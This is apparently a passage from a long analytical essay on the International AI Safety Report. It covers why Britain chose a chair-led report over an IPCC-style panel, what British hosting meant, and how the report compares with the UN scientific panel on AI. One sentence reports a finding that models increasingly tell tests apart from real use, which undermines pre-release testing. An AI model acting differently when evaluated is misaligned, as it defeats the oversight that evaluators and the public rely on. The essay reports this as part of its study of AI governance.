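### Would a panel have been slow?

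The IPCC produced its first assessment much faster than its modern ones, which take five to seven years and make an "IPCC for AI" seem far too slow for a technology that changes every few months. The Panel completed that first assessment at a meeting in Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990, 21 months after its first session, and it had to organise itself in the same period.

So founding an international panel need not take years. Founding also can't explain why the IPCC's cycles are so long today, since the IPCC already has an office, rules and a membership, and now takes about three times as long.

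Government approval only partly explains why IPCC reports take years. The line-by-line approval session lasts about a week, and most of the remaining time goes into drafting and review. Authors are probably more careful throughout because they expect a hard session, but the IPCC would still be slow if governments skipped it. Member governments can cause longer delays through their control over scope and schedule, as their recent failures to agree on a timetable show.

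The Global Partnership on AI took two years to launch, even though it had no line-by-line approval, because its founders disagreed about its purpose. The IPCC could start quickly partly because two UN agencies created and hosted it. A new AI organisation would have needed a similar parent body, or governments that already agreed on its purpose.

A panel working at the IPCC's early pace would have missed the Seoul summit of May 2024 by more than a year. The first full edition of Bengio's commissioned report came out almost 15 months after Bletchley, about six months sooner than a panel at that pace would have finished, and an interim version came out before it. Even six months may exaggerate the advantage, because the IPCC's first assessment was a larger job.

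But Britain's October plan, as far as anyone has described it, required neither a new organisation nor approval by governments. So the speed argument, though strong against a copy of the IPCC, is weaker against the panel that Britain actually proposed.

### A new organisation, or the United Nations?

Clifford said on X at the start of October that Britain wasn't trying to found a new organisation, at least for the risks of the most advanced AI. Perhaps there was no panel because countries couldn't agree to found one, but there is no evidence that governments discussed the idea at Bletchley and failed to agree.

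Clifford and his colleagues would have had little time to set up a permanent organisation. He told MPs that he had arrived in the technology department only ten weeks earlier. In that time they had to negotiate a declaration, a testing agreement and two future summits, and a permanent organisation would have added arguments about money, membership and location. Suleyman and Schmidt called their panel an "above all achievable next step", but the IPAIS outline had left funding and governance for further discussion. The panel may have been achievable eventually, but it could not have been set up by 2 November.

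Some governments might have welcomed a lasting body. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission was pushing for an international process on frontier AI safety, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had called for an IPCC-style panel in September. According to Clifford, she welcomed the report because it matched that idea. His remark suggests that one of the panel's most prominent supporters did not see the report as a defeat, though he was speaking for her.

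Clifford said Britain was fully engaged with the UN's new advisory body on AI, but that one concern about relying on it for the next summit was that "these things traditionally take a long time". This explains why Britain didn't leave the report to the UN, but not why a British-backed panel couldn't write it.

A better argument for the UN's influence, though only an inference, is that a permanent panel would have looked like a rival to whatever the UN was about to propose, and many governments would have had to choose between them. A report with one deadline did not force that choice. The Chair's statement is consistent with this, since it promises to "inform and complement" the UN's work. However, Sunak said that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the expert panel, so Guterres apparently hadn't asked Britain to give it up.

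### Bargaining, China and the choice of risks

Governments negotiate over IPCC summaries, and Britain may have wanted to avoid that with its own report. Suleyman and Schmidt had argued for leaving out diplomats two weeks before the summit, so officials almost certainly knew of the argument. The February rules are consistent with this motive, because they give Bengio the final say.

This explanation for the change of plan is only inferred, though. Moving to a chair's report removed the chance that a government would choose an author and tell that person what to write. It didn't take away a promised power to approve the text, because neither the speech nor the published account of the October papers gave governments one. Clifford's preference for nominees from outside government would have reduced the risk of interference, but he didn't give that as his reason. When Bell mentioned the time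 it takes 28 people to agree, Clifford talked about dates and didn't mention political interference.

There is even less evidence that the panel model was dropped because of rivalry between the United States and China. Both countries supported the report, and Clifford told MPs he would expect China to take part in the Korean summit too. Distrust would have been a serious problem for a new organisation, which would have needed rules on voting and access to companies' data, but less of one for a panel that only summarised published studies. American and Chinese nominees would still have found it awkward to sign the same chapter on military risks, for example, but no participant has given that as a reason for making them advisers.

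The disagreement over which risks to cover is better documented than its effect on the panel. When the committee's chair asked Clifford where agreement had been hardest, he picked out three subjects:

- *Open-source models.* Some delegates wanted developers to publish powerful models so that anyone could inspect and adapt them. Others feared that nobody could take a dangerous model back once it was out.
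- *The meaning of safety.* Countries had a broad range of views on whether bias and unequal economic effects belonged under that heading.
- *"AI takers and AI makers".* A few companies in the United States, London and China could afford to train the largest models. Delegates from elsewhere wanted to know where that left their countries.

Clifford was talking about the declaration and the roundtables, not the report, but nominees would have brought the same disputes into a writing group. A country worried about jobs could have nominated a labour economist and another a specialist in biological weapons, and each might reasonably have expected a chapter. Pouget and colleagues later wrote that a narrow scope for any such assessment may frustrate governments more worried about missing AI's benefits, such as China and France. A wide scope, they added, may make Britain and the United States fear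 that the discussion of risk is being diluted.

Britain dealt with this by letting Bengio decide the scope. He interpreted it more broadly than the Chair's statement suggested, but he could do so without a negotiation. Officials plausibly saw this as an advantage beforehand, but nobody has said so.

### A result on the day

*What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?* (2023), a magazine article published that December, described the summit as Sunak's attempt to make Britain a major player in AI and "cement himself a political legacy". Milligan and Deutsch had also written that he wanted to put Britain at the forefront of AI. These accounts report a political motive, though most prime ministers who host a summit hope to get credit for it.

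Clifford testified that, in the summer, the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. He placed the report among four more substantive outcomes that were "at the upper end" of their hopes. On 2 November, Britain could name a famous scientist, a subject and a deadline, but not the members of a global panel, because governments hadn't nominated them yet.

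Sunak's wish for credit helps explain why there was a commissioned report to announce that day and why he claimed to have won agreement to the panel. It doesn't explain why the nominees had to be advisers, because a prime minister looking for a legacy would presumably rather found a global panel than order a literature review.

Britain also had a precedent for ordering an assessment by itself. In 2006 it published the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the government had commissioned. According to Pouget and colleagues, the UN then used the review in its own work. No source connects the review with the decisions at Bletchley, but officials short of time often use a format they know, and commissions under a respected chair are very familiar in Whitehall.

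The evidence suggests that the panel model was dropped for lack of time. Britain wanted a report within six months and found a chair who would do it, so it needed writers before other governments could provide them. When officials wrote the rules that winter, they kept that arrangement and gave the nominees the remaining role. This is an inference, and it would be wrong if, for example, a draft showed that a government had refused to let foreign nominees write the text.

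### Can an assessment be fast, inclusive and independent?

Pouget and colleagues argue that no single process can meet all the demands on an AI assessment. Policymakers who help draft it accept the findings more readily but slow the work. If governments stay out of the drafting, scientists can move faster and treat uncertain questions more freely, but governments then have less reason to act on the result. A broad scope attracts more countries but also gives them more to disagree about.

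They therefore recommend two reports. Under the UN, governments and scientists would produce a broad assessment over several years, much as the IPCC does. A separate international body would publish a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control its text, and policymakers might endorse the questions but would have little say over the answers. The two groups could share advisers or hold joint events, so long as a delay in one report didn't hold up the other.

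The paper came out in August 2024, so it can't show what British officials thought ten months earlier. It grew out of an expert workshop that July and relies on comparisons with a few other organisations. It doesn't measure how much time each extra country adds. Its 24 authors didn't all agree with every point, and they concede that if the world could have only one process, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable choice.

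One weakness in the argument is that inclusion can mean either involving people from many countries or giving their governments control. The interim report had nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and still appeared within seven months of Bletchley. Pouget and colleagues reply, in effect, that a few dozen mostly rich countries don't represent the whole world, which is true. But adding thirty advisers need not double the time for comments, because they can all read the draft in the same month. Giving thirty more governments the power to block a sentence would delay the report much more.

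Wide participation may therefore have fewer drawbacks than the paper suggests, and most of the drawbacks may come from government control. But participation alone may not win much political support, because a minister can easily ignore a report if their country's nominee only commented on it.

Pouget and colleagues discuss a partial way round this, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Governments commission its reports, supply data and review drafts, but don't approve the text. The UN General Assembly then acknowledges the reports in resolutions, which gives them some official standing. They doubt, with good reason, that this model would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economic benefits. They also point out that only 31 countries sit on the committee, but that is slightly more than the 29 states that backed the Bletchley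 report, so its size is no reason to reject the model for a similar group.

The Stern Review also counts against the strict version of the trade-off, because it influenced the UN even though a single government commissioned it. It shows that governments sometimes use work they neither owned nor approved, though one success doesn't show that most commissioned reports will have similar influence. Britain also had no comparable influence over the many countries absent from Bletchley. The UN's own AI panel may become another exception, since it published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans annual ones, according to Mila.

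A year after preparations for the Carnegie workshop, its co-host, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggested changing how reports are approved. Its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes an Advisory Council that could amend a report's language if two-thirds of its members agreed to each change. The council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by the same majority. According to the proposal, the General Assembly already decides its most important questions by a two-thirds majority.

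Under such a rule, a single delegation couldn't hold out until the others accepted a blander sentence, so approval should be faster. But the scientists might be less independent. IPCC delegates usually need the authors' cooperation to change a finding, whereas a two-thirds majority on this council could rewrite one without it. And if the United States or China were outvoted, the report could pass comfortably and still fail to persuade one of the two governments whose companies build most of the leading models.

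## What did it mean that the United Kingdom hosted the report?

As host, Britain commissioned the report's chair, supplied his staff, wrote the rules, decided which countries could nominate experts, and owned the text. Nobody founded an organisation to produce the report, so it has no treaty, member states or employees of its own. It depends on a political promise made at Bletchley and on Britain's willingness to keep doing this work.

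### What Britain supplied

The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), the one-page Chair's statement from Bletchley, says that Britain commissioned Bengio and promised a secretariat "as host of the AI Safety Summit." South Korea, France and India led the later summits, but none of them took over hosting the report. Britain probably kept the role because it already had the staff and nobody had arranged a successor.

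Official documents connect the secretariat with both the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the institute is part of. In May 2024, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that it provided the secretariat. The contact address in the latest edition of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) belongs to the department.

Under the UK government's rules of February 2024, the secretariat handles the recruitment of writers and advises the chair, Bengio, on whom to choose. It also leads the formation of the advisory panel and advises on how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Bengio has the final say, but British officials prepare many of his decisions.

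Under the same rules, the process is meant to be open, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". The exception is strange for a report that relies on published sources, and the rules don't specify which government's secrets it protects.

Neither the Chair's statement nor the rules include a budget, so a government thinking of taking over as host couldn't work out the cost from them. Britain presumably paid its own officials, but the documents don't show how much it spent on them or whether the writers received fees.

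Britain controlled the panel's membership through the summit's guest list. The rules gave one seat to each nation present at Bletchley and one to the UN. In practice an invitation seems to have been enough, since the government's *International AI Safety Report* panel page refers to nominees from nations "invited" to the summit. That would explain why New Zealand had a nominee even though neither of the summit's two texts mentions it.

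The Crown, meaning the British state, owns the report's copyright. This matters less because the 2026 edition has an open licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. The UK government has also withdrawn its web page for the 2025 edition and directs readers to a separate site for that edition and later ones.

| Part of hosting | First report, 2024–25 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning the chair | Britain | Same chair, citing the Bletchley mandate |
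| Staffing the secretariat | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute and Mila |
| Setting the procedures | Britain | Described in the edition itself |
| Deciding who could nominate | Britain, through its invitations to Bletchley | The same countries, without the United States |
| Publishing the text | British government website | The report's own website |
| Owning the text | The Crown | The Crown |

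### What the report gained

British ministers could assign officials to the report at once, without asking another government for money or agreement. By contrast, the founders of the Global Partnership on AI had to negotiate for two years first.

The AI Security Institute also knew the subject. Its *Third progress report* announced the rules for the International AI Safety Report alongside 23 new researchers, recruits from DeepMind and Oxford, and the institute's first tests of advanced models before their release. Pouget and colleagues call the secretariat's deep knowledge "a significant boon" and think the UN would find it difficult to replicate. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, also helped write the safety report, so they were well informed but not entirely detached.

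### What British control cost

Pouget and colleagues list four limitations of the process:

1. The scope was narrow, covering only advanced, general-purpose AI.
2. The report dealt with risks, although many governments and companies cared as much about the benefits.
3. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain set the procedures by itself.
4. The writers relied on published sources. They had no way to use classified or proprietary data, or to take views from the public.

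The clearest drawbacks of having Britain as host concern membership and procedure. Even if the advisory panel later agreed to the rules, as Britain claims, the countries Britain hadn't invited had no say in them.

It is harder to judge how far Britain was responsible for the report's scope. Britain called a summit on frontier AI and then commissioned a report on the same subject, so the subject clearly matched its priorities. But the other governments at Bletchley agreed to it, and Bengio interpreted it broadly in the first report.

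The report's reliance on published sources has little to do with Britain, because companies would probably hesitate to give their secrets to any international report. But this reliance did waste one advantage of hosting the report there, because the institute was testing unreleased models and the report's writers couldn't use the institute's findings unless somebody published them.

Pouget and colleagues call such limitations "inevitable compromises" for something so new and urgent. That is a good defence of the first edition, which was written in a hurry, but it is less convincing for a series that is now several years old.

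British hosting also affected how people saw the report. The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* said of the institute's international work, "We started by launching an independent, international review". Readers may reasonably wonder how independent a review can be when a government institute counts it among its own achievements. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, an article about the Princeton researchers who contributed to the 2025 edition, called that edition a "U.K. government report". If the contributors' own university described it that way, an official in a country outside the panel could easily dismiss it as British.

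### Who could change the text, and who could end the report?

A report has *editorial independence* if its writers decide what goes into it. It has *institutional independence* if it can continue without any one government's permission. A newspaper whose owner never touches the articles but could close the paper has only editorial independence.

The evidence for editorial independence is fairly good, though much of it comes from people with a reason to claim independence. Both the British government and Bengio have claimed that ministers didn't interfere with the content. In the one published dissent, Ireland's nominee objected to the report's tone and gaps but didn't allege British pressure. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues again claim full discretion over the content and add that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

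The report also concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish between a test and real use. This finding was inconvenient for the host, whose AI Security Institute runs such tests and so had some reason to want gentler wording. But the institute may equally have welcomed the finding as an argument for more research, so its inclusion is only weak evidence that officials did not interfere.

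No published evidence shows that British officials abused their position, but outsiders would find it hard to detect subtle influence through the secretariat's advice on writers or its summaries of objections.

The first report had almost no institutional independence. Britain could have ended it by reassigning the secretariat's staff, and the rules gave the other countries no way to object.

### A new government and a new name

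Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, less than two months after the interim report came out. The new Labour government could have stopped after one more version, which was all the rules called for, but in January 2025 it announced that it would provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", with Bengio as chair for 2025. It expected talks at the UN, among the AI safety institutes and elsewhere to inform the choice of a home.

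According to the UK government, the participating countries agreed to this extension. The extension set no deadline for finding the new home, and governments can be very slow to agree when one of them is already doing the work.

It is less clear who renewed Bengio's own appointment. He signs the 2026 edition as chair, and in his foreword he traces the mandate to Bletchley without mentioning a later decision. Perhaps nobody thought a new decision was necessary, since planning began in February 2025 and most of the work fell within the year for which Britain had extended his term.

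The report therefore survived a change of government, but this was a fairly easy test because Labour also wanted to keep the institute. The Paris summit in February 2025, where Bengio's team presented the first full edition, was a harder one. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported that Britain wouldn't discuss its decision. Britain still kept supporting the report, so its officials evidently treated the scientific work as separate from whatever they disliked in the declaration. This is encouraging for anyone worried about the report's dependence on British politics.

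That month the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The new name suggests more interest in weapons and cyberattacks than in bias, and the next edition of the report left out bias, along with privacy, copyright and environmental effects. This may reflect British influence, but Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, to focus on risks from the most capable systems and to complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

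Their explanation is more convincing. The 2026 edition still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which an institute trying to turn the report towards security would probably have cut first. A UN panel was also free to cover the broader subjects, so it made sense not to duplicate its work. Still, the writers justify the new focus partly by quoting the Bletchley Declaration on the particular dangers of frontier AI, and the new edition is closer to what Britain commissioned in 2023 than Bengio's first report was. British officials had no obvious reason to resist the change, whoever suggested it.

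### Who backed the 2026 edition?

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. The announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), went out from Montréal, Bengio's home city. It described the report as "backed" by the advisory panel and cited more than 30 nominating countries and organisations.

Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, so the total exceeds 30 only if the organisations are counted. Compared with the states in the Chair's statement of 2023, the list adds New Zealand and omits the United States. More than two years after Bletchley, every country on it is still from Britain's original guest list. These include China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so the panel extends beyond Britain's allies, but most African, Asian and Latin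 American countries still have no nominee.

The word "backed" can also mislead, because these governments only named someone to comment on drafts. A country on the list hasn't endorsed the findings or promised to act on them.

Two ministers wrote forewords. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, was "delighted to present" the report and hoped that AI would bring security and growth. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, called fair access to computing power and data "essential". That is a policy recommendation, and the report itself makes none. A signed foreword is probably the best place for it, because readers can see whose opinion it is and the scientists don't have to negotiate over it.

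The United States had put a Commerce Department official on the first panel. In February 2026, Bengio confirmed to the press that the US government had commented on earlier versions of the new edition but declined to sign the final one. He presumably meant that it declined to be listed, since countries don't formally sign the report. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. It may have disliked the content, or it may have refused as part of a wider US retreat from international agreements, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

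A general retreat doesn't fully explain the American decision, because the United States endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration later that month. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI. The report should fit that policy easily, since it is not binding and makes no recommendations. Perhaps the word "safety" had become the problem. The article describes how the summit's agenda moved from safety towards adoption and development, but it doesn't connect this with the American decision.

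The refusal did little practical damage. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Harvard were still among the writers, and OpenAI, which had not been a company reviewer in 2025, joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as one. No rule required American consent, so the edition came out before the summit as planned. British hosting made the report more robust in this respect, because a country that lost interest could remove its own name but could not stop publication.

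Relying on a host government also meant that the report could suffer if that government lost interest. A new American administration took office in January 2025, and a year later the United States had withdrawn its support. If the secretariat had been in Washington, Bengio might have lost his staff as well.

### The alternatives to Britain

Well before that, Pouget and colleagues had looked for a permanent home for the annual report on advanced AI that they proposed. They wanted a host with a long-term budget, and gave three candidates provisional marks on competence, independence, inclusiveness and "robustness", by which they meant the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes:

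| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

They didn't rate Britain, but I would rate it "strong" on competence, based on the first report, and "weak" on inclusiveness. I would rate it "mixed" on independence, because it didn't interfere with the text but controlled everything around it. Robustness is the hardest to rate, because the arrangement has worked well so far but depends on one government's budget and priorities.

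*The network of safety institutes* was the natural successor. Ten countries and the EU had committed to set up institutes, so several governments could have shared the cost and the expertise. But the network was smaller than the group at Bletchley and didn't include China. Pouget and colleagues rated it "strong" for robustness because its members were friendly and its work was technical. That rating now looks generous, because the United States, which was due to lead the network's first summit in late 2024, stopped supporting the report soon afterwards.

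The OECD was the safest choice administratively. It publishes expert reports on a yearly schedule, including its Economic Outlook, and it already worked on AI. However, its 38 members usually decide by consensus, so a disagreement could delay the report. China has a form of partner status but isn't a member, and Pouget and colleagues thought it unlikely to join the work as an equal.

*The International Science Council* brings together scientific bodies from around the world, including national academies. It is the only one of the three that governments don't run, which reduces the risk of political interference. But it often raises money project by project, and a report that needed new donors every few years might just depend on them instead of on a government. Companies might also take the council less seriously than they take a state.

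The council's Antarctic research committee shows how such a host could work. Member countries pay for the committee and their delegates set its general direction, while scientists run the research. Countries with smaller research programmes can join without a vote. Pouget and colleagues warn that governments may feel less committed to findings they had little part in, and give the example of marine protected areas in the Southern Ocean, which countries have been negotiating since 2002 despite the committee's solid research.

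A similar arrangement would have suited the AI report better than the paper suggests. Government commitment to the report is already weak, because the nominees only advise. The arrangement would have spread the cost among several countries and opened the membership to others, without giving any of them control over the text.

None of the three became the host, but the 2026 edition uses new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present scenarios for the future of AI. Pouget and colleagues had hoped that the organisations that didn't host the report would help in roughly this way.

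Britain began to share the work with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montréal. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in November 2025, lists eight secretariat staff at the AI Security Institute and five at Mila. The February 2026 edition lists nine at the Institute and five at Mila.

This makes the report somewhat less dependent on Britain, since experienced staff would remain if the British ones left, but more dependent on its chair, Bengio. When the whole secretariat worked for the British government, he and the people who summarised the panel's objections for him had different employers. Now some of those people work at his institute, which may make the process smoother but also gives anyone who already thought the chair had too much power a new reason to worry.

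As of February 2026, Britain and Mila ran the secretariat together, and the Crown owned the text. The edition's staff list doesn't show who pays for the Montréal part. This arrangement was probably still in place in December 2026, because neither Britain nor Bengio appears to have announced a new home for the report. Britain had expected some of the talks about that home to take place at the UN, but the UN now has its own scientific panel, whose first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

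## How does the later United Nations panel compare?

In October 2023, in the same week as Sunak's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced an advisory body on how countries should cooperate in governing AI. The temporary body finished in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, according to the UN's *FAQ* about the panel. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, 32 months after Guterres's announcement. The panel's 40 members are responsible for the text, and no government had to approve it.

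### From a recommendation to 40 members

The UN's members took up both proposals on 22 September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation. They needed most of another year to settle the panel's size, selection and duties.

An early draft, quoted in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments to the negotiators (ICC, 2025), divided the panel into an Expert Committee and an Advisory Committee. The Expert Committee would choose the research topics and oversee everything the panel published, under two chairs appointed by the Secretary-General. By 17 July 2025, negotiators had reached a fourth revision (UN, 2025). In the final text, the panel is a single body that elects its own chairs.

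Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. This dispute may be why the Advisory Committee disappeared, though Oweke doesn't say so. He writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution.

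The General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) takes up four pages and contains these main rules:

- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't join.
- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list, with "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The General Assembly appoints the members.
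- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so.
- One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.
- The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, without prescribing policy. It can add shorter briefs when it sees fit. Military uses are excluded.
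- The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied that autumn. Guterres says in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. Governments could nominate people but weren't guaranteed a seat. This avoided a weakness in Britain's October 2023 plan, which would have left nobody responsible for the mix of skills.

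The UN panel has experts from eight African countries, whereas the International AI Safety Report has nominees from three. It also has experts from Russia, Iran and Pakistan, which had no part in the Bletchley agreement. But its members come from only 37 of the UN's 193 member states.

### What governments wanted from it

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States had insisted on a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. According to the UN account of the meeting, the American representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel and the dialogue pass without a vote. Two Americans can sit on the panel despite their government's opposition because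 members don't represent their governments.

The second full edition of the safety report had come out nine days before this vote, and its list of nominating countries did not include the United States. American support was therefore no easier to keep for a panel that the whole UN had negotiated than for a report that Britain hosted.

Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and several other countries, welcomed the panel and asked its members to protect their independence. China wanted them to treat capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI, as a "core issue". Britain urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. In 2024, it had published rules on the same subjects for its own report.

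Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had links to state institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't vote against him separately.

The governments made all these statements before the panel had written anything, so the statements are evidence of their hopes or fears, not of their opinion of the report.

### How the panel wrote its first report

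The panel held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Guterres told the members that they had a few months to set their working methods, choose priorities and deliver an assessment (Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report came out five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva.

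The UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for that meeting, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called its text preliminary. The *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety, and warns mainly that safeguards aren't keeping up with AI's capabilities. The next annual report is due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

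The UN panel covers a broad range of topics, so it includes evidence that a report on the dangers of advanced AI would probably leave out. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Near the end of its report, the panel lists questions it can't yet answer with confidence, such as whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up to growth across the economy.

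Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Members affirm broad agreement with the report but don't have to endorse every point.

A week after publication, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised this approach in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, and that it played down the disagreement. They have a good point about loss of control. The 2025 safety report sets out three positions on how likely it is. The UN panel warns in its executive summary that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, but gives neither a probability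 nor a range of expert opinion. A consensus rule can easily leave a minister with the least information on the questions that divide experts most. The panel's list of open questions helps a little, because it shows what the panel does not know.

The report also comes close to a recommendation when it calls a platform based at the UN "one promising option" for regular talks among AI developers, governments and scientists. The wording is mild, but the UN created the panel and staffs its secretariat, so a sceptic could fairly ask whether a panel based elsewhere would have written the same sentence.

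### Do governments approve the text?

Governments do not approve the UN panel's findings. The resolution contains no approval session, and the UN states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Tucker and colleagues call it unclear whether governments filter the text as they do at the IPCC, but the formal rules are clearer than that suggests. Informal influence is harder to rule out, for three reasons.

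The panel's secretariat includes nine rapporteurs from five UN bodies, and three people from the United Nations University help with drafting. Oweke writes that governments wanted to confine the UN to administrative and logistical support, partly because its agencies compete with one another for AI work. Helping with drafting goes somewhat further than that, even though the drafters answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters.

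The resolution encourages voluntary contributions and calls for them to be made public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund financially supported the panel's first report. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel names these donors but does not give the amounts or conditions of their contributions.

According to Oweke, four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. The UN's conflict-of-interest rule is stricter than the British one because it defines the interests that candidates must disclose. But it doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and the report doesn't include them.

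The answers to the four questions about any assessment show how different the panel is from the IPCC, although people often compare the two (United Nations University, 2025).

| | IPCC | UN panel | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the process? | The member governments together | The General Assembly sets the mandate, and the members set their own procedures | Britain |
| Who writes? | Volunteer scientists whom a bureau selects | 40 experts whom the Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's list | Writers whom Bengio appoints |
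| Who approves the text? | Governments, line by line for the summary | The panel, by broad consensus | Bengio |
| How long does the mandate last? | Indefinitely | No end date, with a possible review in 2027 | No end date, but dependent on its host |

The UN panel is a little less permanent than its description as a "standing" mechanism suggests. The resolution lets the Assembly decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during a 2027 review of the Compact, when the current members will still have more than a year to serve. But no single government can close the panel, whereas Britain could have cancelled the first safety report.

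The UN panel is therefore not an intergovernmental panel in the IPCC's sense. It is much closer to the annual expert review described in the British papers of October 2023, and differs mainly in who picks the experts. The UN also kept a part of the plan that Britain dropped, by making the appointed experts authors rather than advisers.

### What the dates show

| Counting from | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
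| Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Interim safety report, May 2024 | Just under 7 |
| Sunak's speech, October 2023 | First full safety report, January 2025 | 15 |
| UN advisory body, October 2023 | UN preliminary report, July 2026 | 32 |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN preliminary report, July 2026 | 21 |
| UN resolution, August 2025 | UN preliminary report, July 2026 | 10 |
| UN panel's first meeting, March 2026 | UN preliminary report, July 2026 | Just under 4 |

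The fairest starting point for the UN is probably the Compact, because in 2023 the advisory body was studying AI governance in general and governments had not yet agreed to a panel. The UN panel's preliminary report is also more like the interim safety report than the full one. Counting from the Compact, the UN took 21 months to produce its preliminary report, while Britain took seven months to produce the interim safety report.

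If Britain had left the whole job to the UN in 2023 and the UN had moved at the same pace, the summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi would all have met without a report. British officials had worried that the UN would take a long time, and they were right. Even the diplomat who chaired the co-chairs' briefing for member states remarked on "how bureaucratic and slow this place sometimes can be", according to a UN transcript.

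But the UN spent nearly 17 of those 21 months agreeing on terms and choosing members. Once the 40 experts met, they produced a report in about 17 weeks. Britain's nominees would have had 15 weeks to write the interim safety report. The UN panel's example suggests that this schedule was tight but not absurd.

The comparison therefore supports Britain's choice not to wait for the UN more strongly than its choice to make the nominees advisers rather than authors. A small group of governments could have named authors without 11 months of talks about terms, and the Bletchley countries named their advisers within three months.

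The comparison has limits, because an expert panel in early 2024 would have had a harder task and less suitable people. The UN panel could draw on two full editions of the safety report, and one of its co-chairs had led both. Its members had applied for the work and promised to help with drafting, while many of Britain's nominees were officials with other jobs.

The dates also don't show what British officials were thinking. In November 2023 they could guess that the UN would be slow, but they couldn't know how quickly 40 experts would write once appointed. The safety report may also have affected the UN's pace, by giving negotiators an example to follow or by making a second assessment seem less urgent.

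### Two reports with one chair

On paper, the UN panel covers AI's benefits as well as its harms, while the safety report concentrates on the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems.

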